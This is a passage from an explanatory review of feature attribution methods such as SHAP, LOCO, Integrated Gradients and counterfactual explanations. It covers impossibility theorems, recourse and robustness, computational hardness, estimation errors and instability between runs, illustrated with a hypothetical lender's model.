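MinShap, a recent alternative, uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of the average. It gives feature 1 an attribution of zero, as intended. But it works only if a feature that adds nothing to one coalition also adds nothing to any larger one. The light switches don't meet this condition, because neither is informative until the other is present. In simulations with similar interactions, MinShap gave every feature an attribution of zero.

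For the causal version, Raskutti and colleagues stress that they claim only that cancellation is possible in principle, not that it is common. A zero therefore gives an auditor some evidence that the feature has little effect, but not the proof that the axiom seems to offer.

### Importance in the population

Verdinelli and Wasserman, who measure importance across a whole population, conclude that Shapley values take much more computation than LOCO and have "little to offer beyond LOCO". Shapley values split credit equally among features that are perfect copies of one another, including copies that don't affect the outcome.

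LOCO gives zero to every copy of a duplicated feature, because any one copy can be removed without loss while the others remain. These zeros are easy to misread as meaning that all the copies can be removed. If a lender recorded income in two columns, both would have a LOCO value of zero, but deleting both would remove income altogether.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* proposes that a feature's importance should be zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. The paper calls this a minimal axiom, and Shapley values do not satisfy it. The paper's example of house prices shows why people might want a different rule. The number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information, so a buyer who wants to know what each adds would give both less importance, while someone who only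 wants a good prediction might not.

A feature may also carry information about the outcome that the model's prediction leaves out. In another of the paper's examples, one feature determines the average outcome and a second determines only how widely outcomes vary around that average. A model that correctly predicts the average doesn't use the second feature, which would get a marginal attribution of zero even though it is informative about the spread of outcomes.

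Whether a model passes an audit can depend on the choice of null. Raskutti and colleagues match common definitions of fairness to different nulls. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute, along with everything it causes, would leave predictions the same. A marginal attribution of zero for sex, like the average in Frye and colleagues' census model, does not show that a model meets either definition.

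### Discarding features with small average attributions

Scientists often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over a dataset and discard the features with the smallest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) cites examples from research on subjects including drinking water and invasive trees. Taking absolute values stops one person's positive attribution from cancelling another's negative one, but the contributions to a single person's attribution can still cancel.

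Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features, with data that lie on a ring, for which the marginal SHAP value of the first feature is zero at every data point. The function clearly depends on that feature. A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose a hypothetical lender's model adjusts scores as follows, where brackets mark combinations that no customer has and the other four are equally common:

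| | Low income | Typical income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt | (+30) | 0 | (−30) |
| Typical debt | −10 | (0) | +10 |
| High debt | (+30) | 0 | (−30) |

The customer with a high income and typical debt has an adjustment of +10, and the average adjustment is 0. If income joins first, the marginal version combines the high income with all customers' debts. Half of those combinations give +10 and half give −30, so v falls from 0 to −10. If income joins second, v rises from 0 to +10. Income's attribution is the average of −10 and +10, which is zero, so debt gets the whole +10.

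Income's SHAP value is zero for the other three customers too, so its average absolute SHAP value is zero. But the two customers with typical debt differ only in income, and their adjustments are +10 and −10. Without income, the lender couldn't tell them apart. The SHAP values don't show that the model uses income because their calculation includes the impossible combinations in the corners of the table.

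The remedy is to compute SHAP values for those combinations as well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's marginal SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that occur separately in the data, the function doesn't depend on the feature for any of those combinations. The converse is also true. In the example, a customer with a high income and high debt would have an attribution of −20 for income, which shows that the function depends on income. The theorem also means that if the function depends on a feature, the feature's attribution can't cancel to zero for every combination. The decisive feature in the decision tree has an attribution of zero for (1, 1, 2), but not for all twelve inputs.

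One can shuffle each column of the dataset independently and run SHAP on the shuffled data. For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, suppose a feature's average absolute SHAP value on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar result holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if Kernel SHAP estimates the exact Shapley values poorly.

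The bound is weak unless ε is tiny. A constant can always match a model with outputs between 0 and 1 to within a mean squared error of 0.25, so the theorem improves on this only when ε is below 0.25/d², which is 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.0001 for 50. An average attribution that looks negligible on a chart could easily exceed these thresholds.

The bound also applies only to the shuffled data, not to real customers. Suppose ten yes-or-no features always agree, and each answer is equally common. After shuffling, all 1,024 combinations are equally likely, but only 2 of them occur among real customers. The replacement function could therefore be wrong for every real customer and still have a small average error on the shuffled data. A lender should test it on real data before discarding any features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for selecting features, and they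 offer the shuffling step to people who will use SHAP for this anyway.

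## What attributions reveal about how a model responds to changed inputs

People often use attributions to infer how a model would respond to other inputs. A refused applicant who sees −50 for income wants to know whether a higher income would raise the score, and an auditor wants to know whether changing a protected characteristic would change it. The decision trees in the last section were particular models for which attributions can miss a feature's logical relevance. More recent theorems address whether, across whole classes of models, any way of interpreting the numbers could answer the applicant's and auditor's questions, as premise 4 requires.

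### An end task as a hypothesis test

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) treat an end task as a statistical test. A user sees the attributions for one input and must choose between two claims about how the model behaves near it. For example, the user might have to decide whether raising income by a few thousand raises or lowers the score. The user can follow any rule that relies on the attributions, even one that involves tossing a coin. The rule can also use the input and the baseline, since both are fixed.

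Two probabilities measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first claim when it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user switches to the second claim when that one is true (this is unrelated to the sensitivity axioms of Integrated Gradients). Both are worst-case figures, the lowest probability for any model that fits the claim. A user who ignores the attributions and picks the second claim 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, and the two always add up to 1 when the user is guessing.

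Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is that, for any complete and linear attribution method and under two assumptions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule for reading the attributions is therefore guaranteed to do better than guessing. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP. The researchers expect a similar result for the conditional version, but it would need a different proof. They use "linear" in a narrower sense than Shapley's axiom does. In their sense, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the same attribution as it would if its own function were the whole model.

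The first assumption is that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. If the question is about incomes between 25 and 35, one past customer in the baseline with an income of 40 is enough to meet the baseline condition. The second assumption is that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units meet this assumption, but linear models don't, and for linear models the user can answer the question from the attributions.

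### Two models with the same attributions

The proof uses additive models, in which each feature contributes through its own function, called a component. Suppose the lender's score is c(income) plus a component for debt. Under the marginal version of SHAP, adding income to any coalition changes v by the same amount, so the attribution to income is

φ = c(30) − the average of c over the baseline incomes.

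Integrated Gradients gives the same result if it averages over the same baselines, as every complete and linear method must. Linearity reduces the problem to a model with income as its only feature, and completeness then assigns the whole gap to income. Recovering additive components exactly is one of the best properties of these methods. But the formula contains only the value of c at the applicant's income and the average of c, so it doesn't show whether c is rising or falling at 30.

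As before, half of the past customers have an income of 40 and half have an income of 30. Here are two possible income components, with straight lines between the points shown:

| | c(30) | c(35) | c(40) | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | +10 | +20 | −10 |
| Model B | 0 | −10 | +20 | −10 |

If the debt component is the same in both models, the applicant gets the same score and attributions from each. But raising income from 30 to 33 adds 6 points in model A and subtracts 6 in model B. The attribution could also take any other value. If c(40) were −40 in both models, for example, both attributions would be +20.

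The general proof works the same way. It leaves the model unchanged near the input and attaches a straight line further out, with a slope chosen to give the desired attribution. Any two local behaviours can therefore have identical attributions. A rule that relies on the attributions must then switch to the second claim with the same probability, p, for both models. Its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1.

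The slope at 30 would distinguish the two models, since it is +2 in model A and −2 in model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output reacts to small enough changes, and that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to show this because they depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, the gradient can fail too.

When the baseline is a single customer, attributions in any additive model do show how the output would change if a feature were set to its baseline value. If that customer has an income of 40, the attribution to income is −20 in both models, and raising the applicant's income to 40 would add exactly 20 points in both. Models A and B differ only in how their outputs change between the applicant's income and 40.

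### How often the sign misleads

Model B is contrived, and a lender might reasonably ask how often a real model behaves like it. Bilodeau and colleagues give one answer for a very simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is at least 2 and a is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The input is x = 1. The baseline values average 0, and their nth powers have an average, m, between 1/2 and 1. Then

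- the attribution is a(1 − m) − 1
- the slope at the input is na − 1.

The slope and the attribution have opposite signs whenever a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). That range always includes the interval from 1/2 to 2, and a falls in that interval with a probability of about 29%. Someone who assumes that raising x raises the output when the attribution is positive, and lowers it when the attribution is negative, will therefore be wrong more than a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2, m = 0.75 and a = 1, the model is x² − x. Its slope at the input is +1, but the attribution is −0.75.

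The attribution in this example is still useful, because anyone who knew the form of the model and the baseline could solve a/4 − 1 = −0.75, find that a = 1, and work out every output. But with one feature, the sign of the attribution only shows whether the output is above or below the average baseline output, so it shouldn't be read as the direction in which the output would move if the feature increased.

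Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, covering subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs per network. They used these explanations to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they moved each feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and ran the network on the results.

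SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, three methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better. These were the gradient, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the model's outputs there. On the images, no method did much better than guessing.

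The test itself probably accounts for part of the poor result on the first task. It treats a larger attribution as evidence that raising the feature raises the output, as some published applications do. But in a linear model with average values as the baseline, a below-average income gets a negative attribution exactly when a higher income would raise the output. The test doesn't correct for this, though a careful user could. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with a baseline of minimum values than with one of average values, since no feature can be below its minimum. The experiments are good evidence against the usual reading of the sign, but weaker evidence that a better rule couldn't get useful information from the attributions.

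The networks were also small, and the image tests concerned single pixels, which few users ask about. The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how common models like B are in practice.

### Querying the model directly

For anyone who can run the model, entering the changed input and reading the new output is simpler than using attributions.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many such queries it takes to find out whether a model reacts to a feature at all. Suppose the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the feature. The user wants to distinguish a model whose output stays constant within a distance δ of the input from one whose output rises by at least ε somewhere in that range. The test runs the model at n random points in the range and reports a reaction if the output rises at any of them. It never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. Its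 sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

because a peak of height ε must be at least 2ε/L wide, and each random point has that much chance of landing on it. When d features change together, the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is raised to the power d.

Their example is a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. The user wants to detect a 1% change in the output when the pixels change by up to 5%, and L is 1. Each query then has a chance of 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, of landing on the peak. The researchers estimate that the user would need roughly 20,000 evaluations for a sensitivity of about 90%.

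That figure assumes that the peak isn't at the edge of the tested range. If the model reacts most when all ten pixels change by the full 5%, only a corner of the peak lies inside the range. Each query is then 1,024 times less likely to find it, and the search needs more than 20 million evaluations. For a single feature, 11 evaluations are enough even with the peak at the edge. The researchers prove that no other way of choosing queries does much better in the worst case, so the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

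Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, used queries to check the explanations that lenders might send to refused applicants. They trained models on three public lending datasets. For every refused applicant, they ran the model on each feasible change to a single feature, which excluded changes to features such as age. They then looked at the four features with the largest SHAP values, since four is the number of reasons that US guidance recommends giving. The results for logistic regression, as percentages of refused applicants, were:

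| Dataset | Some single-feature change would bring approval | The top four SHAP features include one that would | The same, with unchangeable features removed from the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| german | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| givemecredit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

The first column shows the most that any such list could achieve. On the german dataset, SHAP's list never included a feature that could have changed the decision on its own, although three-quarters of the applicants had one. Removing the unchangeable features improved the results a great deal, but they still fell short of the maximum.

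A list of features also leaves out the direction and size of the change needed. In a more complex model, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 for whom the only change in income that would secure the loan was earning at least 581 less. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%.

Queries have limits too, because applicants usually can't run the lender's model. A query also changes the number in a field without showing what else would change in the person's life, and its answer applies only to the current model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that if many applicants follow advice based on a query and the lender then refits the model, the advice may stop working.

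### What an attribution rules out

The theorem about guessing concerns one question the user has chosen in advance. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask whether an explanation reveals anything at all about the model's other outputs.

In their framework, the user starts with a class of possible models, such as all decision trees. Learning the applicant's score rules out every model that gives the applicant a different score, and learning the explanation rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative if, for a random sample of other customers, there is some positive probability that it rules out a combination of their scores that the applicant's score alone left possible. This is a weak requirement, because ruling out one far-fetched combination is enough. An explanation that doesn't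 meet it leaves the user knowing no more about any finite set of other customers than the prediction alone did.

Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP values fail this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, even if the software computes them exactly. In the loan example, the calculation uses only the model's average score and its outputs for inputs that share the applicant's income or debt. A customer whose income and debt both differ from the applicant's therefore affects the attributions only through the average. A deep enough tree can isolate each such customer in a tiny region and give that region any score. A small adjustment to the tree's scores for other inputs that share neither the applicant's income nor debt then restores the average, so the applicant's attributions stay exactly the same.

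The proof assumes that the features vary continuously, so that no two customers have exactly the same income or debt. Lending data often contains counts and yes-or-no answers, which many customers share, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

SHAP is also uninformative for additive models whose components are trees of unlimited depth, even though each attribution in these models is exactly the component's value minus its average. The attribution for income describes its component only at the applicant's own income. Attributions for a thousand customers would give each component's value at a thousand points, up to a constant, but a tree of unlimited depth could still take any values between those points. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations.

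SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, each of which assigns one output. By completeness, the user can subtract the sum of the attributions from the score to get the model's average output. A sample of customers can be varied enough to use all the leaves. Their scores then largely determine the tree, including its average, so any combination of scores that implies a different average is impossible. But the proof uses only the average output, which the lender could publish as a single number.

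Individual attributions are also useful for very shallow trees. Suppose the applicant knows that the model is a tree with a single split, and receives attributions of −85 for income and 0 for debt. The split must be on income, so reducing the debt cannot change the score. If the tree could be deeper, changing the debt could still change the score despite its attribution of 0.

Limiting a model's complexity may not make its attributions more informative if features are strongly correlated. Günther and colleagues consider two features that are always equal and a simple model that is constant on each square of a grid. All real data lies on the diagonal, but marginal SHAP values also depend on squares off the diagonal, where the model can return anything. A user who already knows the average output learns nothing more about real cases from the attributions.

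This framework counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. Someone with good reason to think that trained models rarely contain tiny boxes could still draw probable conclusions from an attribution. Günther and colleagues leave that case to future work, and they accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code. They are concerned with high-stakes uses, where people expect explanations to be reliable.

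### Recourse and robustness

Recourse means getting a better decision by changing one's own input, rather than contesting the decision. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that an attribution method that provides recourse cannot also be robust, even if it doesn't have to satisfy completeness or linearity.

An attribution method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards a change that would get a person what they want, whenever such a change is within their reach. It is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that nearly identical people get nearly identical advice. For any reasonable measure of what people want from the output, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

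The model can be as simple as f(x) = x². Suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2. If x is from −0.75 to 0.75, they can succeed by either increasing or decreasing it. Below that range only a decrease works, so the attribution must be negative, and above it only an increase works, so the attribution must be positive. If the attribution varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere in the range, and a person there gets no advice although they could succeed.

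Counterfactual explanations always provide recourse when it exists, so they cannot guarantee robustness. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle and approves everyone outside it, two almost identical applicants on opposite sides of the centre would get opposite advice, because the nearest point outside the circle is in the opposite direction for each.

This result covers more methods than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, because it applies to every method that gives a single number per feature. But it covers fewer inputs, since the conflict arises where the right advice has to switch direction, whereas complete and linear methods can fail at any input.

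Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, since such an explanation is meant to provide recourse. They also suggest reporting several possible directions instead of one, so that the explanation need not jump between them. They prove that recourse and robustness are both possible if the set of approved inputs is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two approved inputs never leaves the set. Each refused applicant then has a single nearest approved input, which moves smoothly as the applicant's details change.

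The hypothetical lender's model meets this condition. With its penalty and its cut-off of 580, it approves exactly those applicants whose debt is at most half their income. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, the nearest approved input is an income of 32 and a debt of 16. A small change in the applicant's figures would change this advice only slightly.

### What a known limit on the model restores

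Like convexity, a known limit on how steeply the score can change makes an explanation more useful. Suppose the applicant knows that the model is additive and that the score never changes by more than 3 points per thousand of income. An attribution of −10 means that the income component is 20 points higher at 40 than at 30. It can rise by at most 15 points between 35 and 40, so it must be at least 5 points higher at 35 than at 30. Earning 5,000 more would therefore add at least 5 points, which rules out model B.

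The same limit on steepness doesn't help with an attribution of zero, because the component could rise and then fall back, or fall and then recover. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem, which requires a rule to work for every model in the class, still applies under such a limit.

Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only how steep the model can be, because the slope could change completely just beyond the input. It becomes informative if the user also knows how fast the slope can change. For example, if the score rises by 2 points per thousand at the applicant's income, and that slope changes by at most 0.1 for each further thousand, raising income by 10,000 adds between 15 and 25 points. This limit on how fast the slope changes doesn't have to hold everywhere, so the lender could report it with the gradient and the distance over which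 it applies.

Someone has to establish these limits and tell the person who receives the explanation. This is easy for a linear model or a small tree, but much harder for the ensembles of trees that lenders often use. An ensemble of 500 trees, each of depth 6, is equivalent to a single tree that could be 3,000 splits deep. Günther and colleagues' proof for trees of depth K uses a sample of roughly 2ᴷ points, so at that depth it does not cover datasets of realistic size.

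A counterfactual is informative without any such limit if it is the nearest input with a different decision, because every input closer to the applicant must then have the same decision as the applicant. The lender in the example could therefore guarantee that no change smaller than the one to 32 and 16 would bring approval. However, most software searches for counterfactuals heuristically and doesn't prove that it has found the nearest one. Without that proof, the applicant learns the decision for only one other input and can't be certain of the decisions for inputs in between.

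## How the computed numbers differ from the exact values

Most SHAP software, like most counterfactual software, examines only some of the possibilities that its definition covers. The Shapley value averages over all 2ᵈ coalitions of d features, or 1,048,576 coalitions for 20 features. The marginal version also requires running the model on each coalition once for every past customer in the background sample, which supplies values for the absent features. With 100 customers, a single exact explanation takes about 105 million runs. The software therefore estimates the values from a sample of coalitions or uses a shortcut that works for one kind of model. Premise 5 (the software computes the values that the theorem describes) is true only to the extent that these methods come close to the exact values.

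### When exact values are feasible

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output if the features are independent. Because of completeness, subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the model's output gives the average. Conversely, one can find the Shapley values by computing the average output several times with altered feature probabilities, then solving a set of linear equations.

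Exact values are therefore fast to compute for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs. Computing them for the predicted probability of a logistic regression is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. No known algorithm can do that in polynomial time. Exact marginal values for the log odds are easy to compute, because the model is linear in log odds.

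The conditional version is much harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that it is #P-hard when a dataset supplies the distribution, even for a model that just returns one of its features. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to the other versions. The table combines the two papers' results for distributions given by a dataset. "Fast" means polynomial time.

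| Model | Single baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, or ensemble that adds its trees' outputs | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that votes for a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network with sigmoid units | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A lender with a tree ensemble can therefore get exact attributions quickly for a score, but not in general for a decision the trees reach by voting. These results describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case, but a neural network with ten features has only 1,024 coalitions, and a laptop can evaluate them all.

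### Sampling random orders

Permutation sampling uses a random selection of the d! orders of arrival. For each order, the software starts from the baseline, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's estimate is the average of its changes.

The changes within one order add up to the gap, so completeness holds exactly, however few orders the software draws. A null player gets exactly zero because all its changes are zero. Linearity is exact if the software uses the same orders for every model. Symmetry holds only in the limit as the number of orders grows, since two interchangeable features can get different estimates if one happens to come earlier in more of the drawn orders.

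In the loan example, income contributes −20 when it is added first and −80 when it is added second. If 60 of 100 random orders put income first, the estimates are −44 for income and −76 for debt, instead of the exact values of −50 and −70. The two errors cancel, so the estimates still sum to −120.

The size of the error is easy to predict. Income's contributions have a standard deviation of 30 points, so after m orders its estimate has a standard error of 30/√m. That is 3 points after 100 orders, and it takes 10,000 orders to reach 0.3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives a firm guarantee. If a feature's contributions span a range r, the estimate is within ε of the exact value with a probability of at least 1 − δ after

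(r²/2ε²) × ln(2/δ) orders.

Income's range is 60, so 738 orders are enough to keep the error within 3 points with 95% probability. The number of orders needed for one feature doesn't depend on d, although each order requires evaluating about d coalitions.

Running each order in reverse as well removes much of the error. An effect that requires two features is credited to one of them in the original order and to the other in the reverse, so each gets the correct half on average. The loan example then needs only one order and its reverse. An effect that requires three features still causes errors, because the feature added between the other two gets no credit in either direction.

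### KernelSHAP's regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates all the attributions together by fitting a linear formula to the coalition values. It relies on an older result that the Shapley values are the numbers φᵢ that minimise

Σ w(S) × [v(S) − v(∅) − (the sum of φᵢ over the features in S)]²

subject to completeness. The outer sum covers every coalition except the empty and full ones. The weight w(S) is 1/(c × |S| × (d − |S|)), where c is the number of coalitions of the same size as S.

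In the loan example, the formula's targets are −20 for income alone and −40 for debt alone, but φ₁ + φ₂ must equal −120. The targets sum to only −60, and both coalitions have the same weight, so the best fit misses each target by 30, giving φ₁ = −50 and φ₂ = −70.

With many features, KernelSHAP draws a sample of coalitions, favouring those with large weights, and fits the formula to the sample. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that for a purely additive game the result is exact once the sample is varied enough to determine the formula. For other games it can be badly wrong. Suppose the lender adds a third feature, the last digit of the applicant's phone number, which the model ignores. If the sample contains just two coalitions, income alone and debt alone, the formula can match both targets exactly, with −20 for income and −40 for debt. Completeness then requires the remaining −60 to be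 assigned to the phone number.

This sample is far too small, but it shows why a correct sum doesn't mean the individual values are correct. KernelSHAP imposes the sum as a constraint, so the total is right even when half of it is assigned to a null player. The consistency promised in the AWS guidance also fails. The phone number contributes nothing to any coalition in this model or in one that always returns the same score, so its value should be the same for both, but its estimate is −60 for this model and would be zero for the constant one.

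Better implementations sample each coalition together with its complement. Adding "debt and phone number" and "income and phone number" to the sample above gives −50, −70 and 0, which are the exact values. Pairing removes the error from any effect that requires only two features, provided the sample determines the formula. Interactions among three or more features can still give a null player a non-zero estimate.

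Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured these errors on eight datasets. They used tree ensembles, for which they could compute exact values, and allowed about ten coalition evaluations per feature. On the dataset with the largest errors, the median error was about 30% of the overall size of the attributions for basic KernelSHAP and 13% for the optimised version in the SHAP library, although both methods satisfy completeness.

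Their own method, Leverage SHAP, had a median error of about 10% on that dataset. It samples according to leverage scores, which measure how much each coalition can influence the fitted formula. They proved that these scores give every coalition size an equal share of the sample, whereas KernelSHAP draws too many very small and very large coalitions. They also proved that, with a number of evaluations that grows roughly as d log d + d/ε, Leverage SHAP will probably satisfy

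sum of squared errors ≤ ε × γ × sum of squared attributions

where γ measures how badly an additive formula fits the game. A model with strong interactions therefore needs more evaluations for the same accuracy.

This bound covers the total error, so a feature with a small attribution could still get the wrong sign. Musco and Witter explain that guaranteeing each value to within a fixed percentage is NP-hard. When they first submitted their paper, nobody had proved a comparable bound for KernelSHAP with a finite sample, but researchers have since done so. *Adalina* (2026) proves that a modified version of KernelSHAP needs on the order of (d/ε²) × log(1/δ) evaluations. Users can also estimate the error from the sample itself. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) does this with the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many resampled sets of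 coalitions.

### TreeSHAP's two algorithms

TreeSHAP avoids sampling coalitions because a tree has far fewer leaves than there are coalitions. Its marginal version compares the applicant with one background customer at a time. A mixture of the two people reaches a particular leaf only if it passes every test on the way there. Where only the applicant's value passes, the feature must be present, and where only the customer's value passes, it must be absent. If a leaf with output c needs p features present and q absent, then

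- each of the p features gets c × (p − 1)! q! / (p + q)!
- each of the q features gets −c × p! (q − 1)! / (p + q)!

For example, a leaf that deducts 60 points applies only when income is low and debt is high, so each feature gets −30. The algorithm adds up these shares over all leaves and trees, then averages the totals over the background customers.

The result is exact for the game that those customers define, so all of Shapley's axioms hold. The remaining error comes from using a sample of customers to represent the population. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the sample size, while the running time is proportional to it. TreeSHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows. Filom and colleagues avoid this trade-off for CatBoost, a library whose trees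 apply the same test to every branch at a given level. They calculate the attributions for every leaf in advance from the proportions of training data that the trees already store.

The older path-dependent version needs no background sample. When a tree tests a present feature, the method follows the applicant's branch. When the tree tests an absent feature, the method follows both branches and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. The shares at each node depend on which tests came earlier.

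Filom and colleagues give an example with two features. The output is 2.03 if feature 2 is negative. Otherwise it is 1 if feature 1 is negative and 2 if feature 1 is positive. In the data, both features are negative for 33% of people and both are positive for 39%. Only feature 1 is negative for 27%, and only feature 2 is negative for 1%. One tree can compute this function by testing feature 2 first, and another by testing feature 1 first. For a person with only feature 1 negative, the output is 1, against an average of 1.74, and the attributions are:

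| Method and tree | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, feature 2 tested first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, feature 1 tested first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The difference comes from how the trees treat coalitions of one feature. When only feature 2 is present, the tree with feature 2 at its root averages over the people with a positive feature 2, which gives 1.59, the conditional average. The other tree averages over everybody's feature 1, which gives 1.40, the marginal average. When only feature 1 is present, the first tree gives the marginal average and the other gives the conditional one, so each tree combines a marginal average with a conditional average.

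The two trees compute the same function, so this violates implementation invariance. The top-ranked feature differs for at least 27% of the data. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that both first splits are almost equally good by a training algorithm's criterion, which means training could produce either tree. More data would not help, because the path-dependent values don't converge to the marginal or conditional ones. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) describes another pair of trees with identical predictions, for which the path-dependent version gives the same feature a positive attribution in one tree and a negative one in the other.

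The next table lists which axioms hold for each estimate, taking as given the value function that the algorithm uses.

| Estimate | Completeness | Null player | Symmetry | Linearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Exact | Exact | In the limit | Exact if the models share orders |
| KernelSHAP with sampled coalitions | Exact | In the limit | In the limit | Exact if the models share coalitions |
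| TreeSHAP, marginal | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |

The path-dependent version satisfies all four axioms, but for a value function that depends on how somebody happened to build the trees.

### Variation between runs

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, tested how much the attributions change when someone simply runs the software again. They kept the model and the person fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each with a different random background sample of 100 rows, a size common in SHAP's tutorials. The results for a neural network were:

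| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different top features | People whose five runs did not all agree on the top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

Give Me Some Credit, a dataset for predicting serious late payment, has ten features, so the software could evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. The instability therefore comes from the background sample. The set of top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background rows, and still differed in 19% with 1,600 rows.

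The attributions moved very little in these tests, but many were small and close together, so slight shifts could change their rankings. This matters most to someone who reports a short list of reasons, as lenders often do. In one German Credit case, the model was 94% confident that the applicant was a bad risk. The top three features were the loan amount, existing credits and the loan's duration in one run, and savings, the current account and credit history in another. No feature was in the top three in more than three of the five runs. This applicant was unusual, since the typical applicant had three features that were in the top three in at least four runs.

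Repeatable results aren't necessarily accurate. Some users replace the background sample with a small set of typical customers constructed by a clustering algorithm. Hwang and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those for the full background data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples. The constructed customers define a different game from the full background data, so the software computed consistent values for a game other than the intended one.

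Software settings can also give zero attributions to features that aren't null players. For a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, Hwang and colleagues used an option that keeps only ten non-zero attributions. Two runs typically shared only about half of their ten features, so the 268 zeros in a run are not evidence that the model ignored those features.

One remedy is a larger background sample. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) recommends the largest feasible sample, even the whole training set, though it tested only one model on one dataset. Computing time grows in proportion to the sample. With 100 rows, Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor to explain the predictions for 9,000 borrowers once. They recommend running the software several times and reporting the range of each attribution and how often each feature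 appears in the top three.

Attributions averaged over many people vary less than attributions for one person. *φ-Table* (2025) compared feature rankings from 50, 100 and 300 explained cases with a ranking from up to 600, and found that the rankings were already stable in the smaller samples. So even when the feature ranking for a whole portfolio is reliable, the top reason for one applicant's refusal can be unreliable.

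### Small input changes and disagreement between methods

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) measured how much attributions shift after changes outside the software, such as slight noise in the input, duplicated features and small updates to the model. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, they score an explanation as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original attributions and those after the change. A score of 1 means the attributions stayed the same. They found that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable even under these small changes, in tests on brain recordings, movement data, electricity demand and images.

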